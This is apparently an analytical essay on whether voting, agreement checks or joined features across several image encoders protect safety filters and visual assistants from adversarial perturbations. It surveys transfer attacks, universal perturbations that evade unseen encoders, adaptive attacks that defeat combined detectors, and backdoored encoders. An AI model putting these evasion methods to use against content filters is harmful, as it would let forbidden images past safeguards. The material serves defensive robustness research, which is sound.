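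Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and each got a different set so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a trusted program.

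Of the programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. But Knight and Leveson found substantially more joint failures than independence predicts, and in some cases eight programs failed at once. With failure rates this low, independent programs would have had less than one chance in 300 million of producing even one such case in the whole experiment. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, according to their conclusion as quoted on the blog of Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software.

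Their explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. The experiment covered only one problem, and all the programmers were students. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result so strongly that the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

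The burden of proof is on anyone who assumes that different encoders fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that spare hardware works so well because parts wear out independently, but that design faults in software are not necessarily independent. An encoder's weakness to perturbations is more like a design fault than wear.

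Testing may not settle whether different encoders fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Safety filters don't need to be as reliable as aircraft, but testing them for independence is similarly difficult. If two filters each miss one forbidden photo in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same photo about one time in a million. To be 95% confident that the joint rate is no higher than that, engineers would need to test about 3 million forbidden photos without a joint miss.

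Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) attributes new interest in N-version programming to language models having made programs cheap to write. If one language model writes every version, its tendencies are another possible cause of shared mistakes.

### How much a shared cause matters

Safety engineers describe partial dependence with a simple formula. Suppose each of two encoders misreads a photo with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that affects both encoders at once. Then, ignoring the small chance that shared and separate failures coincide,

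P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Here βp is the probability of a shared failure, and (1 − β)p is the probability that one encoder fails for a reason of its own. For n encoders, the exponent is n instead of 2. The table gives the probability that all n fail when p = 0.05.

| β | Two encoders | Three encoders | Five encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.1 | 0.0070 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |
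| 0.5 | 0.0256 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Adding encoders never reduces the probability that they all fail on the same photo below βp. At β = 0.1, a second encoder cuts these failures from 5% of photos to 0.7%, and three more only bring the figure down to 0.5%. At β = 0.5, the second encoder only halves the risk, and further encoders add almost no benefit.

Shared causes matter even more when the encoders are accurate. With p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, two encoders fail together about 2.8 times as often as independent encoders would. With p = 0.001 and the same β, they fail together about 100 times as often as independent encoders would.

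The platform's engineers could estimate β by running two encoders on the same ordinary photos and counting the joint mistakes. They would learn little about attacks from this estimate, because an attacker can search for inputs on which both encoders fail. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values, and a limit of 16/255 on each change allows up to 33 settings per value. The number of permitted versions of one photo therefore has more than 228,000 digits. The attacker needs only one version that both encoders misread, and some could exist even if the encoders disagreed about almost all the versions.

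### Attacks within and across encoder families

Zhang and colleagues measured blind transfer and a joint search against two encoders. They made targeted perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on one encoder and tested them on others. Two of their four encoders are vision transformers (OpenCLIP-ViT and ImageBind), and the other two are derived from a CLIP model built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The table gives the percentage of photos that each target encoder assigned to the attacker's label.

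| Attack made on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP-ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP-ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
| AudioCLIP | 0 | 0 | – | 92 |
| OpenCLIP-ResNet-50 | 0 | 0 | 88 | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Attacks made on a single encoder almost always worked on the other encoder in the same family and almost never on the other family. But when the attacker optimised one perturbation against both OpenCLIP models together, it fooled both of them on every photo (last row). Perturbations that fool both families therefore exist, though attacks aimed at one family rarely find them by chance. This makes a filter built on a ResNet a weaker backup for one built on a vision transformer than the single-encoder results alone might suggest.

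Transfer within each family is weaker evidence that different encoders fail together than it first appears. ImageBind's developers used a frozen OpenCLIP image encoder, so the 100% transfer between ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT may amount to attacking the same network twice. The AudioCLIP in the table is a partly trained version that its developers released for compatibility with CLIP. The attacks didn't transfer to the fully trained version, which suggests that enough further training can stop attacks from transferring between related encoders. Pulfer and colleagues' results for fully fine-tuned encoders also suggest this.

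In the last row, the attacker also had two of the four targets and a close relative of each of the others, so the result provides little evidence about an encoder of unknown origin. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing one when they attacked Amazon's Titan, whose design is secret. Only 3% of their jointly made perturbations fooled it directly. Refining those perturbations by querying Titan raised the success rate to 42%, compared with 30% for queries alone. At Amazon's prices, the combined attack cost a little over a dollar per photo.

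They suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that the method may also work on unrelated encoders. They tested only 50 photos, so the 3% could be one or two of them. Still, keeping an encoder secret seems to offer considerable protection against an attacker who can't query it and much less against one who can.

### One pattern against many encoders

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a platform uses can try to cover all the likely ones. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used pools of 16, 32 and 64 public CLIP-style encoders, and made a single universal perturbation from each pool, meaning one pattern that can be added to any image. At each step, the method picks several encoders from the pool, favouring those that the current pattern fools least, and adjusts the pattern against them. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 12/255 of its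 range.

They then added the pattern to images and tested it on nine encoders that weren't in any pool, including five from OpenAI and one SigLIP model. They define the success rate as the share of an encoder's normal performance that the attack removes. For example, an encoder that normally labels 70% of photos correctly would label about 26% correctly under an attack with a 63% success rate. The table gives averages over the nine encoders.

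| Encoders in the pool | Classification, eight datasets | Classification, ImageNet only | Finding an image's caption | Finding a caption's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

The attacker gains most from the first few encoders. Going from one to 16 added 20.8 points to average classification success, or about 5 points per doubling. The next doubling added 4.4 points and the last added 2.0. Most of the benefit came from having a pool, since choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9% success.

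This slowdown didn't appear with other kinds of perturbation. A visible patch made with 16 encoders succeeded 49.9% of the time on average, and one made with 64 encoders succeeded 96.0% of the time. However, Huang and colleagues also relaxed the penalty on the patch's size as the pool grew, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the extra encoders.

These results look very different from Zhang and colleagues' 0% across families, but theirs were targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones like these. Hu and colleagues' untargeted attack also worked across unlike architectures. Huang and colleagues still found that architecture matters, since patterns made on ResNets did poorly against vision transformers, while patterns made on vision transformers could fool convolutional networks.

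A large pool makes targeted attacks transfer too. Huang and colleagues chose ten target sentences and made a pattern for each. With 64 encoders in the pool, the pattern moved 57.2% of ImageNet photos closer to the attacker's sentence than to any real category, again averaged over nine encoders outside the pool. In a search of 3,900 images for the target sentence, an image carrying the pattern ranked about 168th on average. A random image would rank near the middle, but few users scroll even as far as 168th. On the photo-sharing platform, such a pattern could corrupt many tags without reliably putting an advertisement at the top of search results.

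The untargeted patterns also affected visual assistants, but very unevenly. The table shows the share of normal performance that each assistant lost to the pattern made with 64 encoders. OK-VQA and VizWiz are two sets of questions about images.

| Assistant | Vision encoder | Captions | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
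| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 use the same vision encoder, yet on VizWiz the pattern reduced one assistant's performance by 4.0% and the other's by 67.3%. The assistants accept images at different resolutions, so Huang and colleagues stretched the pattern by different amounts. The assistants also use different language models to process the encoder's output. Either difference could explain part of the gap. Sharing an encoder therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will affect two assistants similarly when the attacker has access to neither the encoder nor the assistants.

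A photo must fool both encoders to get past two filters, but the study reports each encoder's losses separately. If two encoders each misread 75.6% of the same set of photos, at least 51.2% of the photos must fool both. Even in the best case, the two filters together would stop fewer than half of the attacker's photos.

### Why encoders have weaknesses in common

Encoders with different weights often learn from the same data. None of Huang and colleagues' nine test encoders is in the pools, but several are related to encoders that are. One is a SigLIP model trained on the WebLI dataset, and the pools of 32 and 64 include a larger SigLIP trained on the same dataset. Another was trained with the CLIPA method on the DataComp dataset, and all three pools include a smaller version of it. The five OpenAI encoders were trained on a dataset that no encoder in the pools used, but many in the pools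 were trained on LAION, which its creators filtered with OpenAI's original CLIP.

The experiment therefore measures transfer among public encoders with overlapping histories. This overlap makes the results more relevant to a platform, which would realistically choose from these same encoders, but it also means the results don't show how well an unrelated encoder would hold up. All the encoders in the study learned to match images with text, so a filter built on DINOv2, which learned without captions, might share fewer of their weaknesses.

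The training objective may matter as much as the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that models rely on features that are predictive but fragile. For instance, a faint texture that nobody notices might appear with dogs across millions of photos. Training rewards any feature that helps match images to captions, so two encoders trained on similar photos may well learn the same texture. A perturbation that imitates it would then mislead both.

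The patterns that Huang and colleagues produced fit this explanation. Many look like buildings mixed with nonsense text, but CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things, such as cheese. When the researchers attacked encoders trained on aerial and satellite images, the patterns resembled such images. The photos used to make the patterns mattered much less. Replacing ImageNet with another dataset lowered the average success rate only from 69.2% to 65.4%, so the attack seems to depend mainly on what the encoders learned.

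*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes more broadly that large models come to represent the world in similar ways even when their designs and data differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a similar concern. If the hypothesis is true, choosing a different supplier will add less and less diversity as models improve.

Encoders with similar representations don't necessarily have similar weaknesses. Two encoders can both place a photo of a wolf closer to one of a dog than to one of a cake, yet respond differently to a perturbation that never occurs in ordinary photos. The two OpenCLIP models that Zhang and colleagues tested were trained with the same contrastive method, but targeted attacks on one never worked on the other. Comparing two encoders' embeddings of clean photos is therefore a poor substitute for attacking both.

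### Blind spots that more models can't remove

Shared data also makes ordinary errors coincide. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with one dataset can train k accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. The answer depends on why the models fail.

Suppose one photo in 10,000 shows a rare type of forbidden weapon, and the platform's engineers train several filters on the same 10,000 labelled photos. The chance that the dataset contains no example of the weapon is

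(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

If the training photos include no examples of the weapon, every filter may let it through, and training another filter on the same photos adds no information about it. The engineers need about 46,000 photos to bring the chance of having no example down to 1%, and about 69,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction takes another 23,000 photos.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the worst case, reducing the probability of a joint failure on a given input to γ requires on the order of log(1/γ) times the usual amount of training data. Training more models doesn't remove this requirement, at least while the number of models, k, is below 1/(2ε), where ε is each model's allowed error rate. With an allowed error rate of 1%, this holds for up to 49 models. The proof uses an artificial problem designed to be hard, so many real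 problems may need less data.

Extra models do help when failures come from chance in the training process, such as the random starting values of the weights. Cohen and colleagues consider a training method that is stable in the following sense. If the random choices stay the same and the dataset changes to another from the same source, the model's answer on a given input stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. If a single model is wrong on that input with probability q, below one half, then k models trained on one dataset with fresh random choices all fail with probability at most

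(2q + √ρ)^k.

The bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0025, the bound is 0.0225 for two models and about 0.003 for three. But training methods this stable need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues say giving each model its own portion of the data is usually more practical.

They also consider models built on one pretrained network, which is the platform's situation. Suppose developers were equally likely to end up with either of two encoders. Components built on one misread a certain photo 1% of the time, and those built on the other misread it 9% of the time, for an average of 5%. Two components with separately trained encoders both fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. If they share an encoder, the probability is (0.01² + 0.09²)/2 = 0.0041. This gap grows as encoder quality varies more. Retraining only the components generally can't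 repair a blind spot in the encoder.

The theorems concern inputs that are hard because the training data happened to omit something, whereas an attacker makes an input hard deliberately. More varied data could teach all the filters to recognise a rare weapon, but the log(1/γ) result gives no reason to expect it would stop an attacker's perturbation. The encoders that Huang and colleagues attacked were trained on web-scale collections. Larger encoders trained on more data were harder to fool, but the patterns still removed most of the nine encoders' average accuracy.

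## Does combining encoders make a system harder to attack?

Running several encoders on each photo can make a system harder to attack if they are combined so that an attacker has to mislead several at once, because a perturbation made for one encoder often fails on an unrelated one. But if misleading any one encoder is enough to change the result, each extra encoder gives the attacker another target.

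### Four ways to combine three encoders

For a given photo, let S_A be the set of all perturbations within a fixed budget that would make a component built on encoder A alone give the wrong answer. S_B and S_C are the corresponding sets for encoders B and C.

The platform's engineers could join the three outputs into one long vector and train a single model on it. A perturbation in any one of the sets may then be enough to fool the model. Suppose the model is a filter that adds up evidence of violence, and each encoder contributes +0.1 for a violent photo, for a total of +0.3. An attack that changes only A's contribution, from +0.1 to −0.4, lowers the total to −0.2, and the photo passes even though B and C still contribute +0.1 each. In the worst case, any perturbation in the union S_A ∪ S_B ∪ S_C works.

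A majority vote of three separate pipelines limits each encoder to one vote, however badly it misreads the photo. The attacker now needs a perturbation that lies in at least two of the sets:

(S_A ∩ S_B) ∪ (S_A ∩ S_C) ∪ (S_B ∩ S_C).

The engineers could also let the system act only when all three pipelines agree. A perturbation must then lie in S_A ∩ S_B ∩ S_C to cause a wrong action, but one that misleads a single encoder can still make the system refuse to act.

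A system's designers could give each component its own encoder, for instance A for the classifier, B for search and C for the filter. A perturbation that fools any one encoder would then mislead the component that uses it, but it must fool all three encoders to mislead every component.

To compare the designs, suppose an attacker prepares 100 altered versions of a forbidden photo. Encoder A misreads 40 of them, B misreads 30 and C misreads 20. A and B share 12 of these errors, A and C share 8, and B and C share 6. Each of these counts includes the 3 versions that all three encoders misread.

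| Design | Versions that succeed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder A for everything | 40 | |
| Encoder C for everything | 20 | |
| Joined features | 67 if one misled encoder is enough | 40 + 30 + 20 − 12 − 8 − 6 + 3 |
| Majority vote | 20 | 12 + 8 + 6 − 2 × 3 |
| Action only when all agree | 3, and another 64 force a refusal | 67 − 3 = 64 |
| One encoder per component | 67 mislead at least one component, 3 mislead all | |

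The vote does no better than encoder C alone, because A and B are weaker and outvote C on nine versions that C reads correctly. Giving each component its own encoder, instead of running everything on A, cuts total failures from 40 to 3. Separate encoders offer no extra protection against someone who only wants to get past the filter, since the filter still depends on C alone and 20 versions fool it.

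An attacker who can't test the versions in advance has to upload them one by one. If K of the 100 versions work, the first success comes after (100 + 1)/(K + 1) uploads on average. That is 1.5 uploads when 67 work, 4.8 when 20 work and 25 when 3 work, so an agreement check would give the platform time to notice the attempts. Even if only 3 versions work, an attacker with copies of all three encoders could find one offline and upload only that one. This attacker needs only a very small overlap, and Zhang and colleagues' joint attack, which fooled two families of encoders on every photo, suggests that overlaps are common.

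Against an informed attacker, a more useful measure is how large a perturbation each design requires. Suppose the smallest perturbations that mislead encoders A, B and C are 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255. An attacker then needs at least 4/255 to mislead two encoders and win a majority vote, and at least 6/255 to mislead all three and get a wrong action past an agreement check. Joined features may fail at 2/255, which is also enough to make an agreement check refuse to act. The true requirements for the vote and the agreement check could be much higher than these minimums. But if 6/255 is enough to defeat the agreement check, it protects against wrong actions no better than C would alone.

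### The evidence on joined features

Developers of visual assistants already join features from several encoders to help the assistants notice fine detail. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects an assistant under attack. They built versions of LLaVA with one or two encoders and a 7-billion-parameter language model. In the two-encoder versions, each encoder had its own trained layer to convert its output for the language model.

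The encoders differed greatly in how well they resist perturbations. Standard CLIP has almost no resistance. FARE is a version of CLIP that its developers hardened with brief adversarial fine-tuning. ViT-H and ViT-G are larger encoders that another team trained on perturbed images at web scale. The attacker had the weights of the whole assistant and optimised each perturbation for 100 steps, so the attack could exploit whichever encoder was easiest to mislead.

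The table gives captioning scores (CIDEr) on the COCO dataset and average accuracy on three sets of questions about images.

| Encoders | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.49 | 12.35 | 8.36 | 57.83 | 18.46 |
| FARE | 117.94 | 61.07 | 46.66 | 54.67 | 32.23 |
| ViT-H | 108.43 | 93.84 | 72.69 | 51.02 | 38.88 |
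| ViT-G | 110.40 | 93.21 | 75.58 | 53.57 | 41.32 |
| ViT-G and CLIP | 125.94 | 18.07 | 10.88 | 57.81 | 17.87 |
| ViT-H and CLIP | 126.42 | 18.27 | 10.82 | 58.62 | 19.22 |
| ViT-G and FARE | 116.79 | 64.76 | 49.29 | 53.91 | 32.13 |
| ViT-H and FARE | 114.96 | 62.14 | 49.39 | 55.29 | 31.31 |
| ViT-G and ViT-H | 108.89 | 94.44 | 77.09 | 53.22 | 41.74 |

With ViT-G alone, the assistant scored 93.21 on captions at 4/255. Adding standard CLIP cut the score to 18.07, and adding FARE instead cut it to 64.76. Each pair scored close to its weaker encoder, and Malik and colleagues conclude that a single, highly robust encoder is the better choice.

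Adding CLIP to ViT-G improved results on ordinary images, which may explain why it did so much harm under attack. The captioning score on clean images rose from 110.40 to 125.94, and accuracy on questions about text in images rose from 24.34% to 46.22%. CLIP's features were therefore useful to the language model, and ordinary training wouldn't teach it to discount them when they conflicted with ViT-G's. Training on perturbed images might, so the failure may be due as much to ordinary training as to combining the encoders.

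In an appendix to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) conclude that an ensemble's robustness is "inherently bounded by its least robust component". Their scores for these encoder pairs are the same as those in *Robust-LLaVA*, so the newer study is not an independent replication.

The scores also don't support a strict bound. At 4/255, ViT-G and ViT-H together did slightly better on captions than either did alone, while ViT-G and CLIP together did slightly worse on questions than CLIP alone. These differences are small for tests of 500 images per dataset. A safer claim is that a joined pair is about as robust as its weaker member.

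A stronger version of the attack uses several reference captions or answers for each image, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images that survive. At 4/255, ViT-G and FARE together kept a captioning score of 38.05, compared with 35.14 for FARE alone. Adding ViT-H, a second hardened encoder with 632 million parameters, to ViT-G brought no benefit on this test, as the pair scored 74.97, compared with 76.59 for ViT-G alone.

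### Why a vote might do better

Both studies tested only joined features, so the rule about the weakest encoder shouldn't be extended to systems that use votes or agreement checks. Another experiment in the 2026 study gives some reason to expect those systems to behave differently. Malik, Naseer and Khan built four assistants with one encoder each and the same language model. They made perturbations against each assistant and tested those perturbations on all four. The table gives captioning scores at 8/255 with the stronger attack.

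| Attack made on the assistant with | CLIP | FARE | ViT-H | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.95 | 114.07 | 108.35 | 109.75 |
| FARE | 44.90 | 19.13 | 105.25 | 104.55 |
| ViT-H | 111.79 | 96.62 | 44.13 | 95.12 |
| ViT-G | 113.79 | 100.19 | 93.09 | 46.57 |

An attack on the CLIP assistant destroyed its captions but barely affected the other three assistants. Sharing a language model did little to help the attack transfer. The attack on FARE did considerable damage to the CLIP assistant, which makes sense because FARE started out as CLIP. The attack on CLIP did much less damage to the FARE assistant.

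Suppose the assistants with CLIP, ViT-H and ViT-G voted on whether a photo showed a weapon. An attacker who targeted only CLIP would probably lose the vote by two to one. To win, the attacker would also have to mislead at least one of the hardened encoders, which generally takes a larger perturbation. A vote can therefore tolerate one weak encoder, although two weak encoders could still outvote a strong one. If a system instead joins CLIP's features with another encoder's, misleading CLIP alone may be enough.

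This prediction needs testing, because the table covers only attacks made on one assistant at a time, and an attacker could optimise one perturbation against two at once. Huang and colleagues' universal patterns, made using many public encoders together, show how much more an attacker can achieve by planning for several encoders.

Voting also requires answers that can be counted, such as three filters' decisions on whether to block a photo. Three assistants will rarely write the same caption, so another model would have to judge whether "a man with a rifle" and "a hunter in a field" agree, and that model could make mistakes too.

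### Training models to have different weaknesses

The overlap between two models' weaknesses isn't fixed, and developers can try to reduce it during training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains several networks together and adds a term to the training objective that rewards more diverse predictions.

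The paper tested five small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories. ADP left accuracy on clean photos almost unchanged, at 93.8% compared with 93.6% for an ordinary ensemble. Under projected gradient descent, the many-step attack described earlier, ADP raised accuracy from 37.4% to 44.2% at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255). The improvement ranged from 4.2 to 44.9 percentage points across the six attacks in that comparison, so the apparent benefit depends heavily on the attack.

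These attackers had the networks' weights. The ADP paper acknowledges that neither its method nor earlier ones can prevent mistakes when the perturbations are larger. It suggests instead measuring how diverse the networks' predictions are and rejecting suspicious images. The paper reports that this form of agreement check detected perturbed images effectively. A convincing test would also need an attacker who tries to cause a wrong answer while keeping the diversity score normal.

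*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains why training for diversity, as ADP does, might help against attackers without the weights. Such an attacker can build an imitation of the defended system, attack the imitation and hope that the perturbation transfers to the original. If ADP reduces transfer between networks, the attack should fail. The paper also notes that earlier tests of ADP did not include the paper's adaptive version of this attack.

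*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) includes ADP among its case studies of attacks on specific defences. Its discussion of another defence that combines several outputs includes a warning that a series of small improvements to an attack can bring an already low accuracy close to zero. Modest gains, such as ADP's 6.8 points under projected gradient descent, are therefore hard to rely on. According to the paper, the other defence would probably be less accurate on ordinary inputs if it answered only when all its outputs agreed, but the effect on robustness is left as an exercise for the reader.

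Later methods, such as DVERGE and TRS, also train the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. This approach is awkward for the photo-sharing platform, which downloads encoders that other companies trained separately. To use ADP, its engineers would have to train the encoders further as a group, losing much of the saving from using public models.

*ATHENA* (2020) comes closer to a vote. It trains many classifiers, each on images transformed in a different way, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. The paper reports that it was difficult to choose just two or three transformations that worked against every kind of attack, so ATHENA uses many. A vote of three encoders could have the same problem if its members are weak against the same attack. ATHENA's classifiers also learn from transformed copies of the same data, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

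### When the attacker knows about the defence

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They distinguished a static attacker, who knows the model but not the defence, from an adaptive one, who knows both and designs the attack accordingly. They tested three combined defences against the adaptive attacker.

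One of these, feature squeezing, checks for disagreement among a single classifier's predictions on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three sets of predicted probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy at separating clean images from those made by a static attacker.

He et al. first attacked the two image changes separately. They measured a perturbation's size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value, so their figures can't be compared with budgets such as 8/255.

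| Images and change | Average size without the change | Average size with it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, colour depth cut to 1 bit | 1.38 | 3.86 | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, 3 × 3 smoothing | 1.38 | 1.29 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, colour depth cut to 3 bits | 0.214 | 0.945 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 2 × 2 smoothing | 0.214 | 0.205 | 100% |

Reducing the number of colours forced the attacker to use perturbations about three to four times as large, but these were still small. Smoothing didn't increase the size at all. To attack the full check, He and colleagues looked for images that the classifier misread in the same way in all three versions, which left no disagreement to detect. The full check was not much stronger than reducing the colours alone.

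They found the same pattern with three detectors that other researchers had designed independently. Fooling all three took a perturbation only slightly larger than the one needed to fool the strongest. In the earlier example, a perturbation of little more than 6/255 would then fool all three encoders. An agreement check would still help against an attacker limited to smaller perturbations, but the two weaker encoders would add almost nothing to the strongest one's protection.

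The experiments used small images and classifiers. The three branches of feature squeezing also share one network, so three separately trained encoders could differ more from one another than those branches do. Even so, the result from He and colleagues is the best warning against judging a vote or an agreement check by how well it stops attackers who don't know it exists.

The 2026 study includes a modern counterpart to feature squeezing. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that adding random noise to a perturbed photo shifts CLIP's features much more than adding it to an ordinary photo. A large difference between noisy copies could therefore indicate an attack, although they used the noise to restore correct captions and answers, not to reject photos. The noise still helped against an attacker who had prepared for it, but they say it doesn't help against one who knows the defence completely.

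### The price of diversity

For a visual assistant, the weakest design also adds the fewest parameters. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 304 million parameters, ViT-H has 632 million and ViT-G has about 1 billion. Adding ViT-G to a CLIP assistant with a 7-billion-parameter language model raises the total from about 7.3 to 8.3 billion, or 14%. A vote of three complete assistants, one for each encoder, would need 21 billion parameters for the language models and about 1.9 billion for the encoders. That total of 22.9 billion is a little over three times the original.

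Voting takes much less computation for a safety filter, which may need only a small classifier behind each encoder. Engineers can reduce the computation further by running two filters first and using the third only if those two disagree. If all three run in parallel on separate processors, the delay is that of the slowest filter, not the sum of all three.

If search combines several encoders, it needs a separate index for each one. Three indexes for a billion photos would take 6.9 terabytes instead of 2.3, and the system would have to merge three rankings for each query. If each component has its own encoder instead, search needs only one index, but the filter can't use the vectors in it. To check old photos against a new rule, the engineers would have to store the filter's vectors too or run its encoder on every photo again.

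Combining filters also changes the number of errors on ordinary uploads. Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 4% of harmless photos and misses 6% of forbidden ones, and the filters' errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmless photos blocked | Forbidden photos published |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Majority vote of three | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Publish only if all three find the photo harmless | 11.5% | 0.02% |

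The vote reduces both kinds of error. Requiring all three filters to pass a photo nearly eliminates missed harmful photos but blocks almost three times as many harmless ones as a single filter does. These figures are optimistic for the vote because real filters share some of their mistakes. If they shared all of them, all three rules would give the same results as a single filter.

The strict rule also makes it easier for an attacker to get a rival's campaign picture blocked, because the attacker has to mislead only one of the three filters. The platform could send disputed pictures to human reviewers, but the attacker could then overwhelm the reviewers with altered pictures.

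Using more encoders also raises the chance that at least one contains a backdoor. With joined features, one backdoor may be enough to control the result, but a majority vote of three fails only if two encoders carry backdoors that respond to the same image. If each of the three has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are is about 0.03%. This may be the strongest argument for voting, because an attacker who plants a backdoor in one encoder can't mislead the others without compromising them too or adding an ordinary perturbation.

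The engineers would have to maintain image preparation code, thresholds and security updates for three encoders, and retest the combination whenever one encoder changed. They would also have to check that the encoders remain different. If two suppliers replaced their encoders with versions of SigLIP 2, the platform would still have three votes, but an attacker might now control two of them with one perturbation.

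## Can one hardened encoder protect everything built on it?

The platform's engineers could harden their existing encoder instead of adding more. Every component uses f's output, so a version of f that resists perturbations might protect all five at once, and other firms could download it too. This is the best argument for sharing an encoder. Engineers usually produce such a version by adversarial fine-tuning.

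### Keeping the clean embeddings in place

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings). It starts with a copy of f, which we can call h. For each training photo x, an attack searches for the perturbation δ that moves h's embedding farthest from the embedding that the original f gave the unaltered photo. Training then adjusts h to reduce that distance. The quantity it minimises is

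L(h, x) = max ‖h(x + δ) − f(x)‖²,

where the maximum runs over all perturbations within the budget. The original f stays fixed and serves only as a reference, and the method needs no labels or captions.

Suppose training has brought the largest distance for a photo down to κ. The unaltered photo is one of the permitted versions (δ = 0), so h(x) is also within κ of f(x), and components built for f receive almost the embedding they expect. For a component with sensitivity L_i,

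‖g_i(h(x + δ)) − g_i(f(x))‖ ≤ L_i · κ.

This is the same inequality used in the case against sharing, but here it helps the defender. It applies to every component that reads only the embedding, including ones not yet built.

However, κ isn't guaranteed to be small. The attack used in training finds the worst perturbation only approximately, and a small κ on the training photos doesn't ensure a small one on new uploads. The formula also applies to the vector in the joint space, while visual assistants usually read patch vectors, so only tests can show whether these assistants benefit.

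Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training. Schlarmann and colleagues hardened CLIP ViT-L/14 with two passes through ImageNet, about 0.02% of the 12.8 billion image views in CLIP's own training. Each image needs ten attack steps, so the total is about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

### Training against class labels

The main earlier method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), uses labels. It embeds a phrase for each ImageNet category and trains the encoder to place a perturbed photo closest to the right phrase. Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with this. First, the training doesn't encourage the encoder to preserve distinctions that ImageNet's categories don't need. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so the length can change freely even though it is part of what an assistant's language model receives.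 Developers could fix the second problem by retraining the layer between the encoder and the language model, but the first has no easy solution.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested both methods by replacing only the encoder in the assistant LLaVA-1.5. The table shows captioning scores on COCO, accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, and zero-shot classification accuracy averaged over 13 datasets. The attacker had the weights of the whole system.

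| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Classification, clean | Classification, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
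| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

Swapping one encoder improved all three components' performance under attack, which supports the defenders' argument. FARE was about as robust as TeCoA overall and kept more of the original performance on clean images. But the protection is partial, since LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder scored about a third as high under attack as ordinary LLaVA does on clean images.

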